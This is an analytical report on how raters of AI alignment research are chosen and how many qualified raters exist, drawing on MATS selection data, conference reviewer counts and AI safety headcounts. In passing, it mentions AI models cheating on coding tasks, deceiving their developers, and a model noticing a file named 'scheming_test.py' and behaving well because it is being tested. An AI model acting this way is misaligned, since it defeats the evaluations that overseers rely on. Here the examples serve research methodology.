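Carlsmith reconciles much of the dispute by sorting research according to how people can check it. In some work, they only need to see whether a number improved. Most empirical alignment research is more like biology or physics, where experiments can contradict a hypothesis. In what he calls conceptual research, people can't rely on experiments or formal proofs, so they can only think and argue. The table applies his distinction to raters and adds the problem of combining evidence, which Bowkis and colleagues describe.

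| Work to be judged | Example | How a mistake would come to light | What a rater needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving a measurement | Making a model cheat less often on coding tasks | Someone repeats the measurement | Ordinary machine-learning skill |
| Experiments | Testing whether training a model on insecure code makes it misbehave elsewhere | Further experiments contradict the result | Machine-learning skill and knowledge of the topic |
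| Mathematics | Proving when an agent would keep its own decision rule | Someone finds a gap in the proof | Mathematical skill, and a view on whether the definitions fit |
| Conceptual argument | Proposing that AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, before anyone can test it | Someone finds a convincing objection | Knowledge of the main objections, including those from rival schools |
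| Overall safety assessment | Deciding whether several tests show that a model is safe | Possibly only after release | Ability to find assumptions that the tests share |

These categories depend on the available evidence, not on how creative the work is. Carlsmith doesn't count Einstein's theory of relativity as conceptual research, because physicists could test its predictions. Research on a subject can also change category. Early writing about AI systems that behave well only to deceive their developers was conceptual, but researchers have since run experiments on such deception. Someone who judged the early arguments well may not be able to tell whether an experiment has a proper control. People may therefore need different qualifications to judge research on the same subject at different times.

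Even in 2022, Leike accepted that conceptual work was different. He wrote that alignment researchers mostly disagree about whether a given conceptual piece is real progress, and that asking other researchers is a flawed way to measure it but the best available. In a 2026 post about using AI systems for alignment research, he went further and said that evaluating most alignment research takes research taste.

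Some empirical papers also have flaws that reviewers from outside the field may miss. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research AI that writes a test of whether a model is secretly plotting, then saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py". If the model can see the file's name, it may realise that it is being tested and behave well. A reviewer could check the statistics carefully and still miss this. One remedy is to have machine-learning reviewers judge whether the experiment was sound and alignment researchers judge what it implies about other systems. But Wentworth, Leike and Carlsmith all argue from examples and analogies, and none compares how well the two groups judge the same papers.

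### How MATS chooses its fellows

The MATS fellowship selects people to do research, not to rate it, but its mentors' approval can later serve as a credential for raters. MATS (2026) describes how it chose its summer 2026 cohort, the first with a central review of applications. It received 2,203 applications, made about 120 offers (an acceptance rate of 5.4%), and put about 63 more people on a waiting list.

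A language model first screened the applications, then scored the remaining ones against written rubrics. For empirical research, the largest track, MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* gives the formula:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS multiplied an applicant's research score by 1 if their experience was directly relevant, 0.85 if adjacent and 0.60 if distant. A physicist with 80 out of 100 for research skills would lose 16 points from her total if MATS classed her experience as distant. Across all tracks, 1,059 applicants reached the last stage, in which mentors ranked the applicants to their own research groups, known as streams.

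Some of the groups could also use the research-taste test. MATS placed test-takers in four bands, from "exceeds" to "below" expectations, with a separate label for people who cheated with AI tools. For a later round, MATS asks empirical applicants to complete one or two standard assessments of taste and technical skill.

The selection data allow a rare check on such criteria because mentors later rated the fellows from four earlier cohorts. A standard coding test predicted admission fairly well. Given one admitted and one rejected applicant, the admitted one would have the higher score 70–78% of the time. But among the people admitted, test scores had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings, perhaps partly because few people with low scores got in, which narrowed the range of scores. All the application information together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings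 in three successive cohorts. Publication record was the most consistent signal.

This is some evidence for using publications as a qualification, but it concerns doing research well rather than judging it. Mentors also seem to have formed one overall impression of each fellow, since their scores for four qualities rose and fell together. Their ratings therefore can't distinguish fellows with good taste from those who are simply productive programmers.

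Mentors in groups that study the inner workings of models favoured applicants with mathematical and research skills, while those in groups that work on controlling and overseeing AI systems favoured software engineering and soft skills. If these preferences reflect what the work requires, "alignment researcher" is too broad a category for choosing raters, and organisers should match raters to a subfield.

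### How the *Alignment Journal* chooses its reviewers

The new Alignment Journal began inviting papers in 2026 and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Its editors mainly want conceptual and theoretical work. A submission's main claim should still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark is removed from the paper. The editors decline most benchmark papers without review, along with model evaluations that add no theoretical insight. They also decline essays that propose a research agenda without a strong technical or conceptual contribution.

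The Alignment Journal sets no minimum number of papers for reviewers. Under its April 2026 plans, it will announce each submission publicly and let any researcher volunteer to review it or nominate someone else. Editors will assess these candidates on their research expertise. Authors can also suggest reviewers, but editors will usually invite no more than one of the people they suggest. The journal wants some reviewers from neighbouring disciplines and is testing language models to help find suitable people. As at TMLR, the choice of reviewers depends on how well an editor can recognise expertise.

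The journal's eight senior editors have the final say. They include professors at MIT and Stanford, but also Vanessa Kosoy, who leads research at a non-profit. Her profile links to her posts on two forums as well as her papers. The journal therefore gives at least some weight to work outside conferences. But the senior editors must approve new senior editors by consensus, so a researcher whose programme they all reject would struggle to join.

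The journal asks reviewers to judge correctness, insight and value. A paper has enough value if it is the most useful thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. This standard is sensible for a divided field because a reviewer can recommend a paper that matters only to a rival school. Correctness is harder to settle for philosophical work. When the founders announced the journal in *An alignment journal coming soon*, a commenter asked whether it would consider very speculative philosophy and warned that reviewers would find it especially hard to judge. The journal now accepts conceptual arguments if they are "precise enough to be wrong", which gives reviewers a definite claim to dispute.

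For each accepted paper, a reviewer also writes a public summary of its strengths, weaknesses and assumptions. The organisers tried this at a 2025 conference, where Daniel Herrmann reviewed a paper by Demski on when an agent would trust its own decision rule. Herrmann warned that the theorems depend on strong assumptions and that the framework suits one family of decision theories better than another. He also noted that many ways of comparing such theories assume answers to the disputed questions. Readers from another school of thought can use a review like this even if they would have scored the paper differently.

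### People whom publication rules miss

Alignment researchers publish much of their work on LessWrong and the related Alignment Forum, where readers comment and vote. Wentworth's essay and many of the replies to it appeared there. Under ICLR's or ICML's rules, such posts don't count toward qualifying as a reviewer, so a student with two papers on image recognition could review a paper about deceptive AI systems, while someone who had spent five years writing respected posts on the subject could not.

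In the discussion of *Review AI alignment posts to help figure out how to make a proper AI Alignment review*, several participants explain why people avoid conferences. One says that conferences are slow and have few expert reviewers in alignment, so reviewers complain about things that don't matter. He adds that many alignment researchers never learned to write the kind of paper conferences accept. If he is right, a missing publication record sometimes reflects a poor match between the researcher and the conferences rather than a lack of ability.

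Experience of judging research can be just as hard to see. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, says in the same discussion that he gives most of his feedback on papers privately. He estimates that making it public would take perhaps ten times as much work, because he would have to write for strangers and hold himself to a higher standard. A company employee who reviews colleagues' confidential experiments every week also can't show those reviews publicly. An outside organiser can ask the employer for a reference, but can't read the reviews to judge their quality.

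But forum reputation is a poor substitute for a publication record. Votes show that readers liked a post, but those readers may have no relevant expertise. The Alignment Journal says that forums rarely provide deep expert review except for the most popular work. Shah himself finds much alignment writing confused or lacking arguments for its conclusions. He also thinks typical commenters don't know enough machine learning to judge the details of a technical paper. Admitting everyone with popular posts would include some qualified raters who would otherwise be wrongly rejected, but also many unqualified ones.

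A better exception would ask people without papers to submit a critique they have written. A forum writer could submit a detailed criticism of someone else's post, and a company researcher could review a public paper. The novice experiment at ICML suggests that this can work when skilled readers grade the samples. But in alignment, the organiser also has to decide which school of thought the graders should come from.

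### Raters who share their selectors' assumptions

If established researchers choose the raters, they are likely to choose people who agree with them. For example, MATS asked applicants to rank the risks from AI and scored them from 0 to 100 on how closely they matched a reference ranking, as a measure of whether they were working on AI safety "for the right reasons". MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* calls this a cheap and effective screen, in the sense that the score helps predict which applicants mentors will choose, but warns against trusting it blindly. If the mentors and the reference ranking share a mistake, an applicant who has noticed it will get a low score and also be rated poorly by the mentors.

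References can have a similar effect. According to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, the strongest references for empirical-track applicants who reached the last stage came from AI safety organisations. Mentors ranked only 4.4% of the 296 applicants with a referee from an industry outside AI, compared with 9.2% of everyone else. Referees within the field may know better what the work requires. But such references only modestly predicted how mentors later rated fellows, and added little after accounting for other information. They seem to help people get into MATS more than they identify who will do well there.

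MATS says it welcomes people traditional routes may overlook. When a fellow applies to stay for another 6–12 months, it doesn't rely on the mentor alone but also has reviewers assess the fellow's work without knowing whose it is. This removes favouritism towards individuals, but a shared belief about which problems matter can still affect the assessment because the reviewers can see what the work is about.

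Bias shared by raters is most dangerous when an organiser treats their agreement as proof of quality. If people at the two organisations that supplied Baig and colleagues' raters had learned to dismiss a certain line of research, filtering for agreement would have hidden this bias, and an AI system trained on the ratings would have learned it.

### Panels drawn from rival schools

Shah doubts that choosing raters from opposing schools of thought would help much. In the forum discussion, he predicted that reviewers would repeat familiar disagreements about whether the work was worth doing and say little about its details. He also argued that they would have to reason better than the authors to fix the problems he saw. Another participant replied that reviewers only had to make different mistakes from the authors. Shah agreed but still didn't expect them to catch much.

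The reply is correct in principle. Suppose an author overlooks 40% of the flaws in a plan, and so would either of two reviewers, one from the author's school and one from a rival school. If the first reviewer overlooks exactly the same flaws as the author, 40% will survive. If the rival's oversights are independent of the author's, only 16% will survive (0.4 × 0.4). The benefit shrinks if the rival doesn't understand the methods. Someone who studies the abstract theory of agents, for example, may have little useful to say about an experiment on a model's internal workings.

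Another suggestion in the discussion was to split each review into two parts, one on whether the research is worth doing and one on its details. This fits Shah's claim that people often accept a paper's technical claims and argue only about whether it makes progress on alignment. An organiser could therefore have people who know the methods check the details, whatever their school of thought, and use the mixed panel only to judge whether the research is worth doing.

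The organiser should not simply average the panel's scores for importance. If one school gives a plan 9 out of 10 and another gives it 1, the average is 5, the same as for a plan that both schools consider mediocre. A funder might reasonably prefer to fund the first plan, but could not identify it from the averages. Reporting each school's scores separately shows the disagreement, though the funder must still decide whom to believe.

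Someone must also decide which schools of thought to include on a review panel. Shah names several clusters, including Yudkowsky and his colleagues, and researchers who want AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems. Giving each school the same number of seats would give a small school with weak arguments as much influence as a large one with good evidence, while allocating seats by size would favour whatever is already popular. Even rival schools may share a mistake, particularly if their members learned the subject from the same few forums. Reviewers from neighbouring disciplines could help, but they may not know the earlier arguments.

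Asking the panel to argue until it agrees is unlikely to solve this. Shah estimates that he has spent about six months debating such disagreements, and another participant says that a series of published dialogues between leading researchers changed the minds of many readers but not of the people arguing. A different proposal would let reviewers bet on a paper's eventual impact and give more weight to those who win. This would reward foresight over membership of a school of thought, but the results might take years. And if impact were measured by citations from other alignment researchers, reviewers could win by predicting what the field will like, even if the field is wrong.

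## How many qualified raters are there under each criterion?

The number of qualified raters depends heavily on the criterion. About 309,000 people posted a computer science paper on arXiv in 2025, while a list of AI safety organisations from the same year included only 12 full-time equivalents in active groups that study the theory of alignment. The published figures all count people who meet a proxy criterion or were recruited, and none measures how many people have shown that they judge research well.

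### People who write papers

The loosest criterion is having written a paper. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) counted the people who wrote computer science papers on arXiv, where researchers post work before or without peer review. Its figures add up to 308,583 authors in 2025, almost twice the 155,620 in 2021.

Two-thirds of the 2025 authors had posted their first computer science paper on arXiv since 2021. Most were probably not beginners, because about three-quarters of the people who joined between 2010 and 2024 had already published somewhere else. But if each paper's credit is split equally among its authors, the newer authors averaged about a third of a paper each in 2025. Computer science papers on arXiv now have almost five authors on average, so being an author on one paper is weak evidence of a person's ability.

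The count also depends on the years chosen. More than half of the authors from 2021 posted no computer science paper in 2025, although some of them must still be capable judges. Counting everyone active in either year gives about 396,000 people. Both totals include specialists in databases and computer networks who may know little about machine learning, but exclude company researchers who don't publish.

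A conference's authors are a closer match. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng et al., 2026) reports that 76,159 people submitted work to ICML in 2026. ICML accepted 26.6% of their 24,661 papers, so many authors may never have had a paper accepted anywhere.

*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) proposes that submitting a paper should be enough to qualify someone. Each submission would name one of its authors to read other papers, with no requirement for seniority or past acceptances. NeurIPS received 30,709 submissions in 2026, so this rule would have supplied at most that many readers, and fewer if some people were named on several submissions. The proposal assumes that these readers judge as well as today's reviewers, which nobody has measured.

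Arbuzov and colleagues also simulated the effect of a publication rule. After three rounds of their simulated conference, 47% of active authors had a past acceptance, and their average ability was only about a tenth of a standard deviation higher than the other authors'. The rule would therefore have excluded more than half of the authors for very little gain in quality. However, "ability" here means writing good papers, and real authors with long records may differ more from newcomers than simulated ones do.

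### Conference reviewer pools

Reviewer pools are smaller because they contain only people a conference has accepted as reviewers. The table shows the latest figures for four large conferences, with an earlier year for comparison where available.

| Conference | Submissions | Reviewers | Area chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2024 | 15,671 | 13,640 | 1,393 |
| NeurIPS 2025, main track | 21,575 | 20,518 | 1,663 |
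| ICLR 2025 | 11,603 | 18,325 | 823 |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 18,054 or 21,674 | – |
| ICML 2025 | About 12,000 | 10,943 | 1,161 |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 17,886 | 1,728 |
| AAAI-26, first phase | 22,495 | 24,854 | – |

ICLR counted its 2026 reviewers in two ways. ICLR (2026) reported that 18,054 people wrote 76,139 reviews, but *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) notes that the conference's fact sheet lists 21,674 reviewers. The larger figure may include people who joined the pool but never submitted a review. The fact sheet from ICLR (2025) lists 18,325 reviewers, so the pool either shrank by 1% in a year or grew by 18%, depending on which 2026 figure is used. The 18% figure is the fairer comparison because both counts come from fact sheets, but submissions grew faster still, by 68%.

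The 2025 figure was more than double the 8,950 reviewers of 2024. The number of people able to judge machine-learning papers almost certainly did not double in a year. ICLR had begun requiring submitters to supply reviewers, which probably explains much of the increase.

NeurIPS also has two totals. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) gives 20,518 reviewers for the main track. The NeurIPS fact sheet (2025) gives 21,921 "technical reviewers", which probably includes reviewers for the conference's other tracks.

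The ICML reviewer pool grew by 63%, from the 10,943 reported by ICML (2025) to 17,886 in 2026. Submissions roughly doubled over the same period, if the 2025 total is estimated from ICML's 3,260 accepted papers and 27% acceptance rate.

AAAI has the largest pool, partly because it starts with all its authors and removes those who are unqualified. *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes matching papers to 24,854 reviewers in the first phase. Of these reviewers, 16,010, or about two-thirds, had said they were willing or eager to review at least one particular paper. AAAI later thanked more than 28,000 members of its programme committee, a total that may include senior members and people who joined later.

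Adding these pools together would count many people more than once. The latest pools at the four conferences contain 81,312 names, using the lower figure for ICLR, but the conferences do not report how much their pools overlap. The number of different people would be only 24,854 if everyone in the three smaller pools were also an AAAI reviewer, and about 41,000 if the average reviewer served at two of the four conferences. The 10,636 reviewers at ACL Rolling Review in May 2026 would add some more, probably with less overlap because most of their qualifying papers must be on language processing.

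### Does a reviewer pool count qualified people?

A conference's reviewer pool can be smaller than the number of people who meet its criterion. ICML requires one qualified reviewer per submission, so a paper with four qualified authors may supply only one. Researchers who submitted nothing that year may also meet the criterion but not receive an invitation to review.

A pool can also include people who are not qualified. The NeurIPS programme chairs wrote in 2025 that their existing reviewers may not be qualified to review papers on new topics as these emerge. They also had to recruit more area chairs from volunteers, so more area chairs were new to the role at NeurIPS. Su and Su, in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, observe that the pool of high-quality reviewers has grown much more slowly than submissions, but give no number. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity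 under Automation* (2026), which compares reviewer lists at ICLR and NeurIPS, warns that such lists do not measure expertise or how many hours people work.

Some reviewers also leave part of the judging to a language model. Kim and colleagues surveyed 1,486 ICML reviewers and chairs after the 2026 conference. Of the reviewers barred from using a language model, 22.5% said they had used one. Among those allowed limited use, 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use, such as asking a model to find a paper's strengths and weaknesses. People who answer a voluntary survey may not be typical of the 17,886 reviewers, but many of those reviewers clearly did not form all of their judgements alone.

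ICML's stricter criterion for area chairs gives a much smaller count of 1,728 people in 2026, about one for every ten reviewers. More people could probably do the job, because a conference appoints only as many area chairs as its submissions require, and many professors are too busy or never receive an invitation.

### McAleese's count of AI safety researchers

Alignment has no reviewer pool of comparable size, so estimates of how many researchers it has start from the organisations that employ them. In an online forum discussion, *what happened to the only 400 people work in ai safety*, Stephen McAleese gives estimates for AI safety as a whole of about 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. About 600 of the 1,100 do technical work. The other 500 work on subjects such as policy and advocacy, and few of them would be candidates to judge an alignment experiment.

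McAleese counted full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each work half-time count as one. For the September 2025 estimate, he used web searches and an AI research tool to find 70 technical organisations. He then looked at their websites, LinkedIn pages and publications and made what he described as intuitive guesses of how many FTEs each devoted to safety. The total was 645 FTEs, or 620 without the organisations that had closed.

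The total falls quickly if an organiser needs a particular kind of expertise.

| Active groups counted | FTEs | Largest entry |
|---|---|---|
| All technical AI safety | 620 | UK AI Security Institute, 50 |
| Interpretability, the study of models' inner workings | 122 | Anthropic, 40 |
| Evaluations of what models can do and how they behave | 100 | UK AI Security Institute, 50 |
| Agent foundations and other theory | 12 | Dovetail Research, 5 |

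Wentworth argues that judges need to understand systems much more intelligent than people. This criterion would favour candidates from the last row, although some people in other groups have the same knowledge. That row would have 22 FTEs if it still included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which ended its technical work in 2024, according to McAleese.

These divisions are rough because each organisation has only one label. All 40 of Anthropic's FTEs appear under interpretability, even though the company also does other alignment research. Google DeepMind's 30 appear under a miscellaneous heading, so anyone there who studies models' inner workings is not counted in the 122.

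### Objections to the count

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group in California, objected that McAleese had counted people who work at AI safety organisations rather than people who work on AI safety. Many academics do this work in groups with no safety label. McAleese agreed. He had earlier suspected that safety research was growing faster in universities than in the new organisations he tracked, which would make the true number much higher.

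The same critic pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing from the list, including some that call themselves AI safety groups. The list includes a team at Peking University, but an organiser recruiting from it would miss most of the others.

Even the entries for well-known groups are uncertain. McAleese gave the critic's own centre 10 FTEs, down from 25 in 2022, while the critic estimated 18. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. Apart Research, which runs research events and projects, appears twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. McAleese said he would delete the duplicate, and another version of his post gives a total of 604 instead of 620.

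The list also overcounts somewhat. It includes 20 FTEs at the MATS fellowship and 18 at Constellation, a shared research centre, and some of these people may run programmes and offices without doing research.

One reader suspected a larger undercount because McAleese's figures for past years had risen. In 2022 he estimated that the technical field had fewer than 50 people in 2016, but his 2025 graph shows more than 100 for that year. The reader argued that if McAleese tends to discover researchers years after they start, the true number could be 50–100% higher than his latest figure, or 930–1,240 FTEs. But part of the increase arose because the 2025 graph gives each organisation its current staff for every year since it was founded. This exaggerates the early figures without affecting the latest one.

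The apparent growth from about 300 technical researchers in 2022 to 620 in 2025 is also hard to interpret. The 2022 estimate was 277 before rounding, with a range from 99 to 558, and it included 80 people in an "other" category for independent researchers, academics and students. The 2025 list names a few individuals but has no such category. Without that category, the 2022 figure would be 197, and the staff of listed organisations would have more than tripled by 2025 rather than roughly doubled.

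In McAleese's 2025 model, the technical field grows by 21% a year, which would bring it to almost 790 FTEs by December 2026. His previous model's prediction for 2025 was far too low, at 484 FTEs, so even short-term projections can be well off.

Counts by authorship are smaller but old. About 80 people posted on the Alignment Forum during six months of 2022, and a separate database listed about 160 notable people who had worked on AI safety. The forum count could include a student with one post and leave out a professor who publishes only at conferences.

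FTEs are also the wrong unit for counting raters. Ten academics who each spend a fifth of their time on alignment add up to two FTEs, but an organiser could ask all ten for an opinion.

### Do fellowship graduates count?

AI safety research fellowships will produce an estimated 2,000–2,500 graduates in 2026, three to four times the number of FTEs on McAleese's technical list. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so their graduates are highly selected.

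Fellowship graduates would count under a loose criterion based on experience. Baig and colleagues accepted raters with six months in AI safety, which graduates who stay in the field soon reach. According to MATS, 80% of the people who took part before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. If other fellowships had the same rate, the class of 2026 would add 1,600–2,000 people. But MATS is unusually prestigious, and its graduates probably find jobs more easily. The total may also count people twice if they complete two fellowships, and some were already working in the field when they applied.

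Most fellows would probably not qualify under a stricter rule. Many are early in their careers and still need guidance from senior researchers, who are scarce. Few are likely to meet the seniority requirement for an ICML area chair, and a short fellowship may not leave enough time to publish two papers.

Neither answer shows whether they judge well. Some newcomers wrote good trial reviews for ICML in 2020, which is a reason not to dismiss people for being junior, but the organisers had selected those newcomers by reading their work. Fellowship graduates are best treated as a large group of candidates for a screening test. Counting them all as qualified raters would replace one proxy, a publication record, with another, completing a fellowship.

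### A worked estimate

Suppose an organiser wants people to judge plans for alignment experiments and starts from ICML's 76,159 authors. Candidates must meet a publication rule, know alignment research, pass a test and have no conflict of interest with the people whose plans they judge. The organiser multiplies the starting number by the share of people who meet each condition.

| | Low | Middle | High | Where the shares come from | Result if only this share changes |
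|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting pool | 76,159 | 76,159 | 76,159 | Measured | – |
| Meets the publication rule | 15% | 23.5% | 47% | Low assumed; middle from a measured ratio; high simulated | 157–493 |
| Knows alignment research | 1% | 3% | 10% | Assumed | 82–821 |
| Passes the test | 30% | 54% | 78% | Calculated from assumptions | 137–356 |
| Has no conflict of interest | 70% | 85% | 95% | Assumed | 203–275 |
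| **Qualified raters** | **24** | **246** | **2,652** | | |

The middle figure for the publication rule is the number of ICML reviewers divided by the number of authors. This ratio is only a proxy for the share of authors who qualify, because some reviewers had not submitted a paper and some qualified authors did not review. The high figure is the share of authors in Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation who had previously had a paper accepted.

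About 95% of good judges and 13% of weak ones would pass the 40-question test described earlier, so the share of candidates who pass depends on how many of them are good judges. The three cases assume that 20%, 50% and 80% of candidates are good judges.

The high estimate is about 110 times the low one. The last column shows how much each condition contributes to that gap, by moving one share from its low to its high value and keeping the others at their middle values. Knowledge of alignment matters most, changing the estimate tenfold. The publication rule changes it threefold and the test 2.6-fold, while the conflict rule hardly changes it.

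That ranking reflects how uncertain each share is. It doesn't reflect importance, because doubling any share would double the result. Knowledge of alignment comes first because nobody has measured how many ICML authors have it, so its range has to be wide. Surveying a few hundred randomly chosen authors about their subfield would improve the estimate more than studying conflicts of interest.

We can also remove the uncertainty by starting with people who already know the field. If we treat McAleese's 620 FTEs as 620 people and assume that half meet the publication rule, the middle shares for the test and conflicts leave 142 people. Without a publication rule, 285 remain. Both are fairly close to the middle estimate of 246, which is mildly reassuring, although the two calculations share some assumptions.

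None of these figures allows for people who refuse or don't finish. In the 2020 ICML experiment, 134 of the 200 people who volunteered returned a trial review. The same rate would reduce the middle estimate from 246 to 165. The rate would probably be lower among people who had not volunteered.

### Why the shares depend on one another

Multiplying the shares is correct only if each one describes the people who have met the previous conditions. With A for the publication rule, B for knowledge of alignment, C for the test and D for no conflict, the full formula is:

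raters = pool × P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

The share of all authors who know alignment can be very different from P(B given A), the share among those who meet the publication rule. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 authors meet the publication rule and 300 know alignment. With these totals fixed, the number who meet both conditions depends on how much the two groups overlap. If the conditions are independent, 60 authors meet both (10,000 × 0.20 × 0.03). If the 300 mostly write for forums and only a tenth of them meet the publication rule, 30 authors meet both. If the 300 are mostly experienced academics and half of them meet the rule, 150 do.

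The share of raters excluded for conflicts of interest also depends on the subfield. Suppose the organiser needs someone to judge an interpretability plan from Anthropic and rules out Anthropic's staff. On McAleese's figures, that removes 40 of the 620 people in technical AI safety, leaving 94%, but it leaves only 67% of the 122 in interpretability. Excluding former colleagues and co-authors would leave even fewer. The middle share of 85% is therefore probably too generous for narrow subjects, where a conflict rule can exclude many of the best-informed judges.

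Some pairs of conditions may be roughly independent. In the ICML experiment, candidates with and without the required publications were about equally likely to write a successful trial review. This weakly suggests that a publication rule would not much change the share who pass such a test.

### Passing the test and judging well

In the middle case, 537 candidates take the test, and half of them judge well. The test and the conflict rule leave 246 people, of whom about 216 are good judges and 30 are weak ones. The test also rejects about 12 good judges who have no conflict. These errors partly cancel out, so the total of 246 is close to the 228 good judges without a conflict who took the test.

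The low case is worse because only a fifth of the candidates are good judges. About 9 of the 24 people who remain are weak judges, so an organiser who reported 24 qualified raters would overstate the number of good ones by more than half.

Counting only the candidates who pass can also make qualified raters seem much scarcer than they are. If good judges were right only 60% of the time and weak ones guessed, the same test would reject most of the good ones. Of the 537 candidates, about 82 would then pass and have no conflict, compared with 228 good judges without a conflict.
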